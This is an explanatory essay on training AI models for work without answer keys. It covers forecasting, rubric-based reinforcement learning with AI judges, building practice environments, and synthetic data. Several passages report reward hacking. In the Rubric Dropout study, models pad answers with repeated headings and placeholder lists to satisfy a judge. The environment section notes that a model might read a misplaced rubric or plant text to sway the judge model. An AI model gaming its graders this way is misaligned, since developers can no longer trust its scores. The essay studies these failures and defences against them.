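Causal questions are harder still. Suppose forecasters correctly predict that the economy will be weak if the Democrats win in 2026. The Democrats might win because the economy was already weak, so the forecast could be right even if electing them did no economic harm. A system can try to separate cause from correlation by considering many circumstances at once. Ten circumstances with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to consider but manageable for a model. At least one company tries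 something like this, but no study has tested how well it works.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which the player builds a civilisation, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can save a game, change a single decision and play on many times from the same point. By comparing the outcomes, they can check a causal forecast directly, which they can't do with historical events. The real world is harder to predict than Freeciv, but if AI systems are much worse at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones within the game, that would be some evidence of a similar gap outside it.

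Long-range forecasts are hard to test because nobody can wait fifty years to score them. The blog identifies one study of 25-year forecasts, and it covers only human forecasters. AI progress has been hard to forecast even over short periods. Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts regard these errors as essentially one mistake, because AI abilities rise together and a forecaster who underestimates one will underestimate the rest. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical rates works badly for AI. An AI system's success at predicting elections is therefore a weak reason to trust its forecasts of AI progress.

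Forecasting is strong evidence that models can learn judgement even when answers come late. But the models had a large archive of cases to learn from, each with a definite outcome that did not depend on the forecaster's choice. For many decisions, the record shows only how the chosen options turned out. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but never whether those it rejected would have done so. Research groups have the same problem with the projects they reject. A model trained on these records could become good at predicting how accepted loans or projects turn out and still be poor at deciding which to accept.

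AI forecasters might help by predicting how well a plan would work, which would give a developer an immediate score. To compare two campaign plans, for example, a forecaster would estimate the candidate's chance of winning under each. But those estimates are conditional and causal forecasts, and good results on ordinary forecasting questions do not show that they would be accurate enough to train a model on.

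## Training with written criteria and AI judges

When the results of a piece of work would take too long to observe, a developer can ask a judge model to score the work immediately. If the developer only asks for a mark out of ten, the judge has to work out what makes the work good. A rubric gives it a list of things to look for. Rubrics come from education, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how AI researchers used them first to test models and later to train models.

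### One medical question

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) used rubrics as the reward in RL. One of its questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical amount) for a full correction, but correcting too fast can harm him, so the reference answer is to start with about 150.

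A language model turned this reference answer into seven criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. When the team added up marks, these labels stood for weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

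Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. This example uses four of the seven criteria and two invented answers. Answer A calculates the full 780 and recommends giving all of it within four hours. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but leaves out the formula.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full dose | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
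| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why a partial correction is safer at first | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Points out that the test results indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 1.3 / 3.0 ≈ 0.43 | 1.7 / 3.0 ≈ 0.57 |

From here, training works as it does for mathematics. The average reward in this example is 0.50, so the update makes answers like B more probable and answers like A less probable. Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 scientific ones, and sampled 16 answers to each question.

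Answer A could harm the patient, yet it scores only slightly lower than answer B. If the rubric had one more important criterion, for setting out the arithmetic, A would outscore B by 2.0 points to 1.7. The most successful version of the method avoids this problem by having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up marks. The judge can then treat a dangerous dose as decisive.

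### What the rubrics added

In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues reported that training a model with rubrics written for each question improved its score on HealthBench-1k by up to 28% relative to training with a simple rating scale. HealthBench tests health advice against criteria written by doctors, and HealthBench-1k is a sample of 1,000 of its conversations. A later version of the paper reports relative improvements of up to 31% on all of HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The team also compared the method with the untrained model, with ratings by a judge that could see a reference answer, and with one generic rubric for every question, which did worse than the question-specific rubrics.

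The later version also includes an experiment that helps to explain the gain. All the models in it started from the same small model and trained on other HealthBench questions:

| Training method | Score on HealthBench-1k |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that had no reference answer | 32.0% |
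| Rubric by a model that had a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

The best rubric beat the simple rating by 12 points, a 50% relative gain. But a reference answer alone added 7.8 points, so part of the benefit comes from having a good answer to compare with. Untried research directions have no reference answer, so the best guide for such work is the rubric written without one, which still added 8.1 points.

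In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers. Some of the 31% gain may therefore come from learning what GPT-4o-mini rewards. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more trustworthy, because that test has an answer key.

### Comparing answers

AI judges have trouble rating stories consistently one at a time. If a judge gives every story in a group seven out of ten, the model learns nothing from that group. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), the judge compares stories in pairs instead. A story's reward is the fraction of the other stories in its group that it beats, so a story that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7.

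They trained a small model from Qwen3, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. On FictionBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 compared the trained model's stories with those of the untrained model. The trained model won 57.5% of these comparisons after training with ordinary rubric scores, and 69.6% after training with the same rubric and pairwise comparisons.

Comparing every pair of answers takes a lot of computation. Eight answers make 28 pairs and 16 make 120, and the judge may have to compare each pair on several criteria. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) pick one answer at random and compare each of the others with it, so 16 answers need 15 comparisons instead of 120. Their judge also writes new criteria for each pair after noting how the two answers differ. If two plans for moving a hospital differ mainly in how long the emergency department would be short of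 nurses, the judge can make that a criterion even though nobody had listed it.

If the randomly chosen answer is excellent, it may beat all the others, which makes it harder to tell which of those is better. *Tournament Style RL* avoids this by using a fixed set of reference answers that range from poor to good. An answer's reward is the share of reference answers it beats, so a single mistake by the judge changes the reward only slightly. The method beat existing ones on four subjective tasks with two different models, and people who compared the results blind also preferred its results. Once a model beats every reference answer, it probably has nothing more to learn from them, so the developer would need to find better ones.

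### Replacing criteria and searching for faults

A criterion stops being useful for training once every answer in a group meets it, because it then adds the same amount to each answer's reward. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write video scripts and replaced such criteria during training. For example, if every script already contained the chase scene the user asked for, the new criterion might concern whether a character knows something nobody has told him.

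On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 63.7 before training, 72.0 after training with fixed rubrics, and 75.8 after training with new criteria that described flaws. New criteria that described desirable qualities improved on the fixed rubrics by only about half as much. Two earlier methods of changing the criteria did worse than fixed rubrics, perhaps because they also discarded criteria that still separated good scripts from bad.

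GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and marked the final scripts, but people who compared scripts blind also preferred the new method. The small trained model outscored the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 67.4, so the test may measure something narrower than good scriptwriting.

Motwani and colleagues start training with one criterion and add another every 100 updates, keeping the earlier ones. The newest criterion always gets half the weight, so when four are in use, each of the others gets 1/6. Combined with pairwise comparison, this method raised the win rate on FictionBench to 73.9%, only a little above the 69.6% for pairwise comparison alone.

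Pairwise comparison helped less with health advice. Adding criteria gradually improved the HealthBench score by 13.4%, against 8.3% for a fixed rubric, and pairwise comparison raised the improvement only to 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge can easily tell whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but has more trouble judging whether a plot is clear. Comparison therefore helps most where a judge has no firm standard for scoring an answer on its own.

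Some tasks have too many possible faults to list. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write eight-sentence biographies, each containing about 27 separate facts. Checking every fact is slow, so a second model, the critic, picks one that is probably wrong, and an automated checker looks up only that fact in Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writing model gets 0. If it is right, the rewards are reversed. Over training, the critic gets better at finding errors and the writing model makes fewer of them.

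With the larger of the two models tested, this raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89%. Checking every fact during training raised it to 87% and took 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for this method. But the method needs something outside the critic and the model it critiques to confirm each fault. A critic could object that a hospital's plan leaves too few nurses on the night of the move, but that objection couldn't be checked against Wikipedia.

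### Is judging easier than producing?

Most of these methods assume that a model can recognise better work than it can reliably produce. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having a model write several stories for the same prompt, compare every pair and choose the best. GPT-5.2 then judged whether the chosen story was better than one the model had written in a single attempt. A random choice would win half the time, but the model's choice won more often than that, even when it had only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was greater for a model with 8 billion weights than for one with 4 billion.

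The model's own judgements were also good enough to train on. The judge throughout training was a copy of the model from before training. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. They would have agreed on only about 38% if each had independently chosen the trained model's story with a probability of 70.5%, so they were probably responding to the same qualities.

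AI judges agreed less about the size of the improvement. On another set of writing prompts, the trained model won 69% of comparisons when GPT-5.2 judged them and 59% when Claude Opus 4.5 did. When Claude scored the stories against a rubric instead, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one.

Judging an answer may be no easier than producing one when the judge has to solve the problem itself. Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* describes a judge that learns from the answers of the model it will later score. In the first round of RL, the judge earns a reward when its verdict matches a label from a teacher. In the second, its verdicts become the rewards for the other model. When both models had 1.7 billion weights, the trained judge was no better than one that was only given instructions. The same training made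 a judge with 32 billion weights 10 percentage points more accurate.

The larger judge also had to train on the small model's own answers. Judges trained on other models' answers improved on their own tests but did not help to train the small model. A judge apparently needs training on the particular mistakes of the model it scores, and those mistakes change as the model learns.

Judging an answer is much easier with a reference answer to compare it to. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a judge with 7 billion weights to compare free-form answers with a reference. A model of the same size trained with this judge beat one with 72 billion weights by 8.6%. This method extends RL to questions with answers that can be worded in many ways, but someone still has to know the answer.

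The assumption fails most clearly when quality depends on later events, as with Wei's bison-and-broccoli diet or the research proposals in TASTE. A judge can assess how convincing a plan is, so training on its scores may teach a model to write convincing plans whether or not they would work.

AI judges also have trouble scoring the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* argues that over-optimisation comes mainly from rewards that cannot reliably separate excellent answers from merely great ones. Rubrics focused on this distinction substantially reduced the problem. The distinction matters most for forecasts of expert-level judgement, and mistakes in judging do more harm as a model improves.

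### When the score rises and quality falls

A model that trains for long enough against an imperfect judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Scale AI and several universities, measured this with two judges. GPT-4o-mini gave the training rewards. Every 20 updates, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to questions from a different source than the training questions.

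On medical questions, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 updates and fell to about 28% by update 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

If Claude were stricter by a constant amount, that could explain a gap between the judges without reward hacking, but not why Claude's scores fell while the other judge's rose. Claude's errors might still have changed as the answers changed, so Yang and colleagues also read the answers. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. Every late answer to a scientific question ran to the maximum length.

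The proposed fix, rubric dropout, randomly removes some criteria from the reward at each update, so a trick that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the reward when that criterion is missing. All answers to the same question are still scored on the same criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair.

A simplified calculation shows why this might help. Suppose training removes each criterion with probability f. If d is the amount by which one criterion puts an answer ahead of the group's average, the answer's lead varies between updates with variance:

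f(1 − f) × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²)

Two answers can both be one point ahead, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth 0.1 each. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of half a point, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and only 0.16 for the second. A broadly better answer therefore gets a steadier reward than one that is better on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it is the cause.

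For the largest model they trained, the stronger judge gave these scores:

| Criteria removed at each update | Medical: peak | Medical: updates 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: updates 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. Even with half the criteria removed, the score on scientific questions fell 16 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout to the end. But a developer can only find that peak by checking the model regularly with a better judge than the one used for training.

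Near-duplicate criteria make random removal less effective. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%, and it improved results further. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that currently separate answers best, did worse than doing nothing. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) had proposed such a method in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, and Yang and colleagues measured a medical score of 27.0% with it late in training. The method may give the most weight to the criteria that the model is learning to exploit.

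Motwani and colleagues also tried dropout on creative writing. It raised the win rate on FictionBench from 57.5% to 65.7%, but lowered it on the other set of writing prompts from 61.1% to 55.4%.

A better judge would not solve the whole problem, because the rubric may leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of three frontier models to separate judging errors from problems with the rubric. Sometimes the training judge credits an answer with meeting a criterion that the panel marks as unmet. In other cases, even strong judges using the rubric give a higher score to an answer that judges without a rubric rate as worse overall. Claude also marked against written criteria in the dropout study, so its scores would not reveal a fault that no criterion mentions. A rubric for plans to move a hospital could cover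 staffing, cost and safety but omit a dependency that would cause the move to fail.

### Small models and short runs

The gains come mostly from single pieces of text that a judge can read in full. The models were also small:

| Study | Work | Weights in the trained model | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Medical and scientific questions | 7 billion | GPT-4o-mini with a rubric |
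| Motwani and colleagues | Short fiction and health advice | 0.6 to 14 billion | A copy of the untrained model |
| Tian and colleagues | Video scripts | 4 billion | A larger Qwen model |
| Wu and colleagues | Biographies and code | 4 to 8 billion | A critic and an external checker |
| Facebook Research | Mathematics and general instructions | 1.7 billion | A judge with 32 billion weights |
| Su and colleagues | Questions with reference answers | 7 billion | A judge with 7 billion weights |
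| Yang and colleagues | Medical and scientific questions | 1.7 to 8 billion | GPT-4o-mini with a rubric |

None of these experiments trained a model to carry out a plan over weeks and then compared the judge's score with the outcome. Motwani and colleagues propose extending their method to long research tasks by judging the first stage before adding the next. A judge would assess the choice of sources, then the synthesis, then the report. This would give earlier feedback, but the judge would still have to recognise a promising start.

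Improvement also ended after relatively few updates. In the dropout study, ordinary rubric training peaked after 200 to 240 updates, and Motwani and colleagues' model kept improving for more than 1,000. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on checkable answers for 10,400 updates. The comparison is rough because the runs differ in batch size and other ways. But it suggests that, for now, extra computing power stops improving a model's writing or advice much sooner than it stops improving its mathematics.

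Larger models might gain more from judging their own work. With Motwani and colleagues' method, the trained model beat the untrained one in 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6 billion weights and 75.2% at 14 billion. If that trend continued, frontier models would gain even more, but they are much larger than any model in the experiment.

These studies do not show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use rubrics and judge models to train their best systems, or how much of those systems' progress comes from them. Companies are clearly interested, since researchers at Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba contributed to the studies, and Jia and colleagues report gains on Alibaba's internal tests as well as public ones. A leading laboratory has far more computing power than these studies used and can pay experts to write criteria. But Yang and colleagues detected the decline in quality by using a much stronger model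 than the one they were training. A laboratory training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to use as a judge, and would have to rely on people, weaker models or the model itself.

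## Practice environments, synthetic data and records of real use

Even a perfect judge would be of little use without tasks for the model to practise on. AI companies have to build or buy these tasks for office work, which lacks the large stock of problems and answers already available in mathematics and programming. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a manager at Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, who said in February that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. How soon models learn a new kind of work may therefore depend on how fast someone can produce good tasks for it.

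### Building one environment

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a developer might train a model to make good slides. The developer orders a copy of PowerPoint from a data vendor, which often hires consultants and designers to write the rubric or grade sample slides. The vendor might, for example, choose a presentation to the board of a retailer that may close six of its 40 shops.

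The vendor first works out the scenario, including what the board has to decide and which facts should determine the decision. It then creates the files: a workbook of sales by shop, the leases, and two months of email. In one email, the finance director corrects a rent figure that is still wrong in the workbook. The files have to agree everywhere else, or a model will lose marks for noticing the vendor's mistakes. The model also needs working copies of the slide program, a spreadsheet and a mailbox, all of which must return to the same state before each attempt.

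The model might be told to prepare five slides for Thursday's meeting. A program can count the slides and look for the corrected rent, while a judge model uses the rubric to decide whether the recommendation follows from the figures. Testers then look for ways to score well without doing the work. A model might find the rubric in a folder where it was left by mistake, or add text meant to influence the judge model. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that an environment's resistance to such tricks is its most important quality, and one founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to check for them.

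Finally, the vendor adjusts the difficulty. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, so an expert who has not seen the answer should try it. Once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might discard the task for harder ones. The vendor could make this task harder by burying the correction in a long email thread, or easier by mentioning it in the instruction.

Tasks that are difficult for AI models may not stay difficult for long. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes a mathematician who writes problems for the data company Surge AI. He was convinced that no model would solve them for two years, but then saw the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour.

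### What the exercises cost

Most of the available prices come from people who sell or buy environments. Barber and Denain collected some in their interviews. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* gives a price for simple copies of websites, of which OpenAI has bought hundreds. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI laboratories, publishes its average hourly pay, which Dagens PS reports. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found a much higher rate in recruiters' advertisements. Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, estimates how much computing a task uses in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*.

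| Item | Price | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One person interviewed by Barber and Denain |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several people interviewed by Barber and Denain |
| An hour of an expert's time | $111 on average | Mercor |
| An hour of a lawyer's time | $400 | Advertisements reported by PYMNTS |
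| Computing to train on one task | $2,400 over the task's life | Mechanize |

At Mercor's average rate, $200 to $2,000 would pay for about 2 to 18 hours of an expert's time, or fewer after the vendor takes its share. At $400 an hour, $2,000 pays for only five hours of a lawyer's time. One copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads out its cost. A $300,000 copy of Slack used for 500 tasks adds $600 to the cost of each.

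Mechanize assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480. It also assumes that the developer uses each task five times, which brings the total to $2,400 per task. Mechanize uses this estimate to argue that cheap, poor tasks waste expensive computing, and it has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells expensive tasks. The estimate also depends heavily on the length of the attempts, and would fall to $240 if each attempt used 50,000 tokens.

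Money does not seem to be the main limit. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 each, that would buy 500,000 tasks. For comparison, they put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at about $19 billion. Cai (2026), in *State of Data*, estimates far higher spending on data, $10–15 billion a year per laboratory, but does not establish what that includes. Mercor's revenue from all its customers had reached an annual rate of only $2 billion by June 2026, so Cai's figure probably covers much more than purchases of this kind.

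Suppliers disagree about whether experts are scarce. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that demand is three to four times what his company can supply, though scarcity also helps him justify his prices. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. One difficulty is making sure that they do not have a language model write the tasks. Fortune's *AI models are choking on junk data* (2026) blames the rush for data for a large amount of material that does not improve models at all. Developers can increase their budgets faster than they can increase the number of people able to judge the quality of, for example, a legal exercise.

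### Tasks that models write

Models can now do some of this work. For programming, vendors start from real records. ChinaTalk reports that they spend huge amounts on companies' code repositories, which contain both bugs and the engineers' fixes. Each bug supplies a task, and the fix helps show what a correct solution must do. Old legal memos seldom come with a comparable guide to what a correct answer must contain.

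A model can also make existing tasks less tidy. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) takes a long task that already has a score and splits its instruction into pieces of information about the goal, constraints, inputs and context. It then removes a piece and runs agents on what is left to see whether the omission affects the result. If the original request was to send a client's March invoice in euros, the altered one might not mention the currency. A simulated user can supply the missing fact if the agent asks, but in real work each question interrupts somebody, so the agent has to judge whether asking is worthwhile.

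Pu and colleagues built their 285 tasks to test models, but a developer could use the same method for training. It lets a program score one part of judgement, knowing when to ask. The method needs a complete instruction from which a sentence can be removed, so it doesn't cover clients who don't yet know what they want.

The company Paper Instruments trained a model entirely on generated tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. According to its October report, *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), the company considered tasks written by experts but thought them too expensive to produce in the necessary number and variety. It instead used a separate automated process for each field to generate each task's files, instruction and criteria together, then filtered the results for quality and difficulty.

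The report treats the wording of the criteria as the central problem. In one task, the model has to brief a company's board on a revised forecast. The board can adopt the forecast now, but lawyers must still clear anything that outsiders will see. A criterion requiring a particular phrase and a particular order would reject two of the three complete answers in the report. One requiring only "a useful forecast update" would also accept three incomplete answers. Paper Instruments instead checks whether the answer separates what the board can approve now from what the lawyers must still clear.

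Grading criteria are easier to write for invented cases than for real ones, because whoever plants a problem knows where it is, while real cases come without a list of what matters. But a model trained on invented cases may become good at finding planted problems without learning to notice problems that no exercise writer would think of.

Ultramarine started from GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model that other people can train further. Paper Instruments tested its own model and reported these scores:

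| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 Flash | Ultramarine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI Knowledge Work (the company's own test) | 52.0 | 59.3 | 7.3 |
| JobBench | 56.3 | 62.9 | 6.6 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 4.2 |
| FrontierFinance | 50.7 | 53.3 | 2.6 |
| DiligenceBench | 48.2 | 50.6 | 2.4 |
| AutomationBench | 48.8 | 50.2 | 1.4 |

The average gain is 4.1 points, or 3.4 without the company's own test, where the gain was largest. That test probably resembles the training tasks more than the others do. Some of the smaller gains could be noise. On the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.4 with a medium amount of reasoning and 50.5 with a high amount, although more reasoning should help. For some benchmarks, Paper Instruments also took GLM's score from public results instead of running the test, so differences in set-up may have contributed to the gains. Still, if the training had done nothing, all six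 scores would have risen by luck only about one time in 64.

This is fairly good evidence that generated tasks can improve a model at work with no answer key, but weaker evidence that they can improve the most capable models. Ultramarine is a cheap model catching up with expensive ones, and it remained about six points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the company's own test. If stronger models wrote the tasks or judged the answers, part of the gain may have come from learning their judgement, and the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. The results also don't show whether generated tasks work better than tasks written by experts, because no version of Ultramarine was trained on the latter.

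Surge AI, which sells data written by experts, favors data written by people. It used 1,000 expert-made examples to improve a model's score by 8.4 points on a test of following complex instructions. Meta had gained 6.7 points on the same test with about 5,000 worked examples and 14,000 reinforcement learning prompts. Surge AI acknowledges that the starting models and methods differed too much for a controlled comparison. It also cites RubricBench, a controlled comparison in which the same judge was about 27 points more accurate with rubrics written by people than with rubrics written by models.

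Gunjal and colleagues, however, found that rubrics written by a model were slightly better than rubrics written by people for training a model to give health advice, provided the model writing them had seen a reference answer. These results may be compatible. A model seems able to write useful criteria when it has the answer, as it does for a case it invented, but seems much worse at identifying what matters in somebody else's problem.

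### Synthetic data beyond tasks

Developers also use models to produce ordinary training text. A model can rewrite a chapter on contract law as questions and answers, a dialogue and a set of examples. This adds no facts, but it can help a model that needs to see an idea many times to learn it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that current models learned about the transformer (the design behind most language models) from the original paper and from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use the idea in different ways. If a model invented something equally important, it would have to write much of such material itself before the next model could understand the invention well.

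Developers also train models on solutions that have passed a check, like the two working programs in the meeting-room exercise. SemiAnalysis reports that laboratories save the records of earlier training runs and reuse them in later stages. In self-play, a model practises against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate. AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, but the rules of those games determine who won. Two copies of a model could negotiate a lease thousands of times, but unless something else judged the result, they would mainly learn what works on copies of themselves.

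The value of filtered solutions depends on how well the filter separates good from bad. If a share g of the attempts is good, and the filter keeps a good attempt with probability a and a bad one with probability b, the share of good work in what remains is:

ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)

Suppose a test suite keeps 95% of good attempts and 1% of bad ones, and a judge model keeps 80% of good ones and 30% of bad ones. These rates are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers:

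| Good attempts before filtering | Good work after the test suite | Good work after the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 73% |
| 20% | 96% | 40% |
| 2% | 66% | 5% |

The judge does a reasonable job on tasks that the model can already do half the time. On tasks at the edge of the model's ability, where it has the most to learn, nearly all the attempts the judge passes are bad. If the judge's mistakes were random, keeping only attempts that pass twice would raise the share of good work in the 20% row from 40% to 64%. But a judge that passes a confident, well-written error once will probably pass it again.

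A filter can also reduce variety while quality appears to hold up. Suppose a fifth of a model's good stories have an unusual structure, and the judge keeps 80% of the ordinary ones but only 40% of the unusual ones. If the developer trains the model on the stories that are kept and repeats the process, the unusual share falls to 11%, then 6%, then 3%.

Variety can shrink even without a biased judge. If one story in a hundred has some feature, there is a 13% chance that a sample of 200 will contain none with it, and a model that learns only from that sample is unlikely to bring it back. Researchers call the severe form of this loss model collapse. The obvious remedy is to keep adding material from outside the loop. According to Forethought, purely synthetic data often does worse with current methods than a mixture that includes some human data, and models often learn less from text written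 by models than from text written by people. Forethought does not say how large these differences are, so its claims are a reason not to rely on synthetic data alone, but they don't establish a limit on how much synthetic data can add.

### Could better models build better environments?

If models can write the exercises, each generation could help to train the next. Models that are better at programming could build more faithful copies of office software, those better at writing tasks could invent more realistic cases, and those better at judging could catch more attempts to cheat. Patel hopes for faithful copies of applications, but they had not arrived when Barber and Denain did their interviews. One researcher complained to them that "everyone" has a model produce a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training.

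Vendors already rely heavily on models. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor, which supplies human expertise, spends three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries. The salary figure excludes the experts it hires by the hour, to whom Mercor says it pays more than $4 million a day.

Forethought expects progress to slow once this loop has used up what people know. Until now, developers have mostly improved data by drawing on human skill, for example by removing poor text or paying former bankers to build financial models step by step. Models better than any expert would have to create better examples themselves. Forethought thinks they can, partly because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and partly because a model that thinks for a long time can produce work worth imitating.

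Forethought argues that a lack of human examples would slow AI progress but not prevent it from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months, and the lack of examples makes each take 50% longer. They would then take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, so each would still take less time than the one before. This assumes the percentage delay stays the same. It might grow for hard-to-check work, because each generation's mistakes would be subtler and the judge would have to improve just as fast to catch them. Forethought also notes that data in many areas is already close to the level of top experts. If progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

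The loop should work best in AI research, because the people who build the environments do that work every day. If a model designs a poor experiment, its developers can see what went wrong and write an exercise to address it. They can't observe work in a law firm or a hospital this closely. Forethought accepts that even AI research may be short of data, since there is plenty of code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates research taste.

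### Experience that exists only in real use

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) doubts that anything built inside a data centre will be enough to teach models most kinds of work. He thinks that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most work the material to practise on does not exist. Programmers leave behind their code, but negotiators and company founders leave behind memoirs and advice, and learning from these is like learning chess from the commentary without the games. Even a model that needed a thousand times fewer examples would not get better at such work, because there are no examples to learn from.

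He gives two reasons why simulation cannot fill the gap. The first is that developers could not tell whether a simulated task was teaching the real skill, because they would have only their own test to judge by. He notes that maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic checks on SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark. The second, which he calls more speculative, is that some information does not exist until people act. Even customers do not know how they will respond to a new product before it is on sale, so a brilliant simulator would still have nothing to copy.

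Some of Reed's argument has become outdated since May. He uses board games to show the gap between giving good advice and playing well, but by October leading models were beating the median person at the obscure game that Epoch AI chose. However, a program can run that game any number of times, so the result does not weaken his argument about markets. His claim that the data does not exist is also too broad. Legal drafting, hospital scheduling and sales calls produce plenty of records, but AI companies mostly do not have them.

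Dwarkesh Patel makes a related complaint, that AI companies do not use data they already have. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users. Records of that work show what organisations want from models and where models go wrong, but he thinks almost none of it improves the models. Some researchers reply that a model does not need to change its weights if its context window can hold six months of experience on a job. Patel objects that this stored experience cannot keep growing across millions of users, and that what the model learns on one job does not carry over to later ones.

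Paper Instruments considered training on records of real use and decided against it. One difficulty is restoring the files and systems exactly as they were, so that the model can try again. The company thinks careful copies could solve that. Users' unstated wishes are a harder problem. Someone who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue. A reward based on what satisfied that user would penalize a model for ranking the companies by market value, an equally reasonable reading.

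Getting access to companies' data is another obstacle. Forethought reports that businesses selling AI to other companies now win customers by promising never to train on their data, because a company's records may be what sets it apart from its competitors. It expects some companies to change their minds if they are offered higher prices for their data, or if the trained model works only for them. Such exclusive agreements protect the company but slow learning, because nobody combines the experience of many firms. Employees may also refuse to help train their replacements. Some companies are hostile to agents altogether. Barber and Denain report, for example, that Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

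If people cooperated, collecting recordings of their work could be quick. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in one occupation who recorded their screens and surroundings for four months would produce about 300 years of experience. It assumes that AI will by then learn from examples as efficiently as people do, which current models are far from doing. The recordings would also often show what people did without showing whether it was right.

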